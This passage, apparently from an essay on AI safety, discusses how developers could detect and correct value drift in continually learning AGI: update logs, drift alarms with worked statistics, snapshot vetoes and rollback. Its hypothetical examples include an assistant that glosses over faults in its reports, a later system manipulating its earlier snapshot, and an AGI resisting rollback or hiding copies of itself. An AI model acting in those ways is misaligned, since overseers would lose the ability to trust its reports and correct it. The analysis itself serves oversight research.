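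Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, doubts that either tools for reading networks or continuous monitoring would work for AGI. He expects the tools to become impractical in very large systems that keep learning by themselves, and thinks monitoring depends too much on people foreseeing every way the systems could fail. He has in mind vast numbers of independent agents operating in the world, so his objections are weaker for an AGI on its developers' own computers, where they can pause and copy it.

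### Watching the learning itself

Developers could also record every update to the value function, since even small ones can add up to drift. When the inspection assistant learned to gloss over faults, the first update raised the value of doing so by 0.08. The tenth raised it by only 0.03, but that was enough to make the assistant prefer glossing over faults to reporting them. An alarm for large updates would have been least likely to go off at that point. A running total would have been more useful, since it would have shown that the value had risen by 0.52.

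Because updates spread to similar thoughts, developers would have to choose a sample of thoughts and measure how the value of each one changed. Even a complete record of these updates would miss drift caused by a change in concepts. For example, the AGI that began to recommend brain implants did so without any update to its value function.

A record of the system's experiences and rewards could give the earliest warning. The inspection assistant's developers could have predicted its drift by comparing the average rewards for reporting faults and for glossing over them, but only if they knew which reports glossed over a fault. In a record of rewards, an unnoticed omission looks the same as an honest success. The record would also leave out much of the system's own thinking, such as imagined approval or a new moral argument.

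### An alarm for slow drift

The numbers in this example are invented. An AGI gives the intended answer in 95% of cases on a test of its values. Its score then falls by one percentage point a week, and an alarm sounds if it falls by more than two points.

| Week | Score | Fall since previous week | Fall since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | – | – |
| 1 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 93 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 92 | 1 | 3 |
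| 26 | 69 | 1 | 26 |

The alarm sounds in the third week if the developers compare each score with the score at release. If they compare it with the previous week's score instead, the alarm never sounds, even though the system loses 26 points in six months.

Real scores would also vary by chance. With 1,000 independent cases and a true rate of 95%, a score would typically differ from the true rate by about 0.7 points (the standard error, √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000)). The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1 point, so a system that hadn't changed would set off the alarm in about one comparison in fifty. If the true rate fell by one point a week, the comparison with the previous week would set off the alarm in about one week in six at first. The developers might dismiss an alarm as noise if the next few weeks looked normal.

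The cases may not be independent, either. In some of Kaplan's comparisons, using several versions of the same question tripled the variance. The same increase here would raise the standard error of the difference to about 1.7 points, and an unchanged system would set off the alarm in about one comparison in eight. Using four times as many independent questions would halve the standard error. Kaplan found that adding independent questions would improve precision more than a better AI scorer would, since most of the noise came from the models' own randomness.

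The comparison with release stops being useful if developers reset the baseline too readily. Suppose they investigate the fall in the third week, decide it is acceptable and make 92 the new baseline. If they do the same every three weeks, each decision may look as reasonable as Gandhi's decision to take one more pill, but by week 24 they will have accepted a fall of 24 points.

### When to test again

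*RADE* (2026), a framework for using language models safely, proposes a measure of change that doesn't depend on a total score:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for a request x, such as answering it, declining or passing it to someone else. D is the probability that two consecutive versions choose differently. If an update corrects 30 bad choices out of 1,000 and turns 30 good ones bad, the score stays the same but D is 0.06. To catch slow drift, developers would also have to calculate D between the current version and the release version. D still misses changes in content that leave the type of outcome the same, as when the inspection assistant files a report but leaves out the fault.

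Other proposals are meant to avoid unnecessary interventions. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a rule for predictive models that triggers an intervention only if both the incoming data have shifted and the model's reliability has declined. This works when someone can check the predictions, but users' satisfaction with the inspection assistant would not show whether it is reliable.

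In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) propose requiring a full re-evaluation after a large change in abilities or refusals, and new documentation after a smaller drift in behavior. Companies would also have to disclose changes to components such as filters and tools. None of the nine AI providers they examined let outsiders verify that the model in use was the one the company had evaluated. Verification would be even harder for a system that changed every minute. They also warn that companies might optimize for the standard tests while behavior the tests don't cover drifts, and suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some questions secret.

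Repeating every test after every update would be a lot of work. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends repeating only the parts of an evaluation that an update affects, but those parts would be hard to identify in a brain-like AGI. The paper also describes a "shadow" phase, in which a system works alongside the normal process but nobody acts on its output. Developers could similarly let an approved version do the work while a learning copy shadowed it, and replace the approved version only after testing the copy. This would delay the use of whatever the copy had learned. If the AGI thought 100 times faster than a person, a week of testing would be equivalent to almost two years of human thinking.

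*Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to state in advance which events would make them reconsider a test. The same practice seems wise for drift alarms, because a company that profits from an AGI has a reason to explain each alarm away.

### A veto for the earlier self

Byrnes suggests that developers could periodically start up a snapshot of the AGI and let it veto some of its later self's decisions. He calls the idea reasonable and perhaps even good, but not a complete solution. The later system might trick or manipulate the snapshot. The snapshot might also be naive, as Byrnes says his own younger self was, and hold back a later system that had changed for the better.

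The later system would have unusual advantages in manipulating the snapshot. It might remember how it used to think, and it would know things the snapshot had never learned. If the developers restarted the snapshot for each decision, the snapshot wouldn't remember earlier attempts to mislead it. An argument with a 1% chance of succeeding each time would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Developers could limit the number of attempts and give the snapshot a record of them.

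The snapshot could also study the new facts itself instead of relying on the later system's account. But a snapshot that learned enough to understand the decision might begin to drift too. Byrnes thinks an AGI couldn't read the thoughts of an equally capable AGI in real time, and probably couldn't even if it ran a thousand times faster. So the snapshot would have to judge the later system mainly by its plans and results.

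Even a fairly accurate snapshot could block many good plans. Suppose 10 of an AGI's 1,000 plans are corrupt, and the snapshot vetoes 90% of the corrupt plans and 5% of the good ones. It would stop 9 corrupt plans and about 50 good ones. People would have to review its vetoes, and might start overruling them from habit.

A chain of snapshots, each checking the version one month newer, would reduce the gap in knowledge. But it would have the same weakness as comparing each week's score with the previous week's. Each snapshot might accept a small change, even if the release version would have rejected the combined changes.

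### Going back

As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, developers can delete a harmful document that a system looks up, but they don't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights. Restoring a snapshot avoids this problem by removing the pattern along with everything else the system has learned since the snapshot. In the alarm example, the system loses three weeks of learning if the developers act when the alarm sounds, and six months if they wait until week 26.

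Frequent snapshots would reduce the loss if developers knew when the drift began, which they could find out by running a new test on old snapshots. Five tests would be enough to find the first affected version among 26 weekly snapshots if each test halved the number of possibilities, provided the change was lasting and the test clearly detected it.

Developers might also try to restore only the value function and keep the newer world-model, but the two might no longer fit together, as with a freeze. They could instead restore the whole system and let it relearn from its recorded experiences, leaving out the ones that caused the harm. This would take time and computing power, and the developers would have to identify those experiences correctly.

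A rollback doesn't remove the cause of the drift either. If the inspection assistant's developers restored the release version but left its reward unchanged, it would drift again in the same way. A rollback also can't recall the false reports, repair the machines that broke down or delete copies that the AGI has hidden elsewhere. An AGI that guarded its goals might prevent a rollback, so the developers might lose their chance to act long before the damage became obvious.

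### Corruption or growth?

A test can show that an AGI has changed without showing whether it has become worse. Suppose the inspection assistant's developers wrote a test at release that checks whether it reports faults only to the machine's owner. After a year, the assistant also wants to warn workers about faults that could injure them. Its score falls and the alarm sounds, but the workers may consider the change an improvement even if the owner considers it corruption.

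To find the cause, developers could first give the release snapshot the same accident reports and see whether only the assistant's beliefs had changed. If the snapshot still didn't want to warn the workers, they could check whether the assistant had changed after reading about injuries or after workers praised it for taking their side. A desire that came from praise would deserve more suspicion, but it could still be good.

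Someone would have to make the final decision. The company wants to keep its customers, and the users may prefer flattery. The snapshot and the later assistant would each judge by their own values. A regulator or an elected body would have a better claim to speak for the people affected, but might not understand the system well enough. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that their triggers depend on choosing which behaviors matter and how much change to allow, but they leave those choices open.

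An automatic rule would only shift the decision to whoever sets the rule. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a paper on continual learning in language models, describes training that balances current preferences against staying close to earlier versions. In simplified form, training minimizes P + λR, where P measures how badly the model satisfies current preferences and R measures how far it has moved from earlier approved behavior. A larger λ preserves more of the old values, good or bad, and leaves less room for new preferences to replace them. Whoever chooses λ has to weigh the risk of locking in bad values against the chance for values to improve.

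The people who judge the AGI may change as well. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployed agent whose improvement didn't show in its scores until the researchers adjusted for which reviewers had given them. Reviewers who worked with an AGI for years might gradually adopt its standards. Developers could check for this by asking current reviewers to rescore the release version's answers without knowing which version wrote them. If the answers score lower than they did at release, the reviewers' standards have probably changed.
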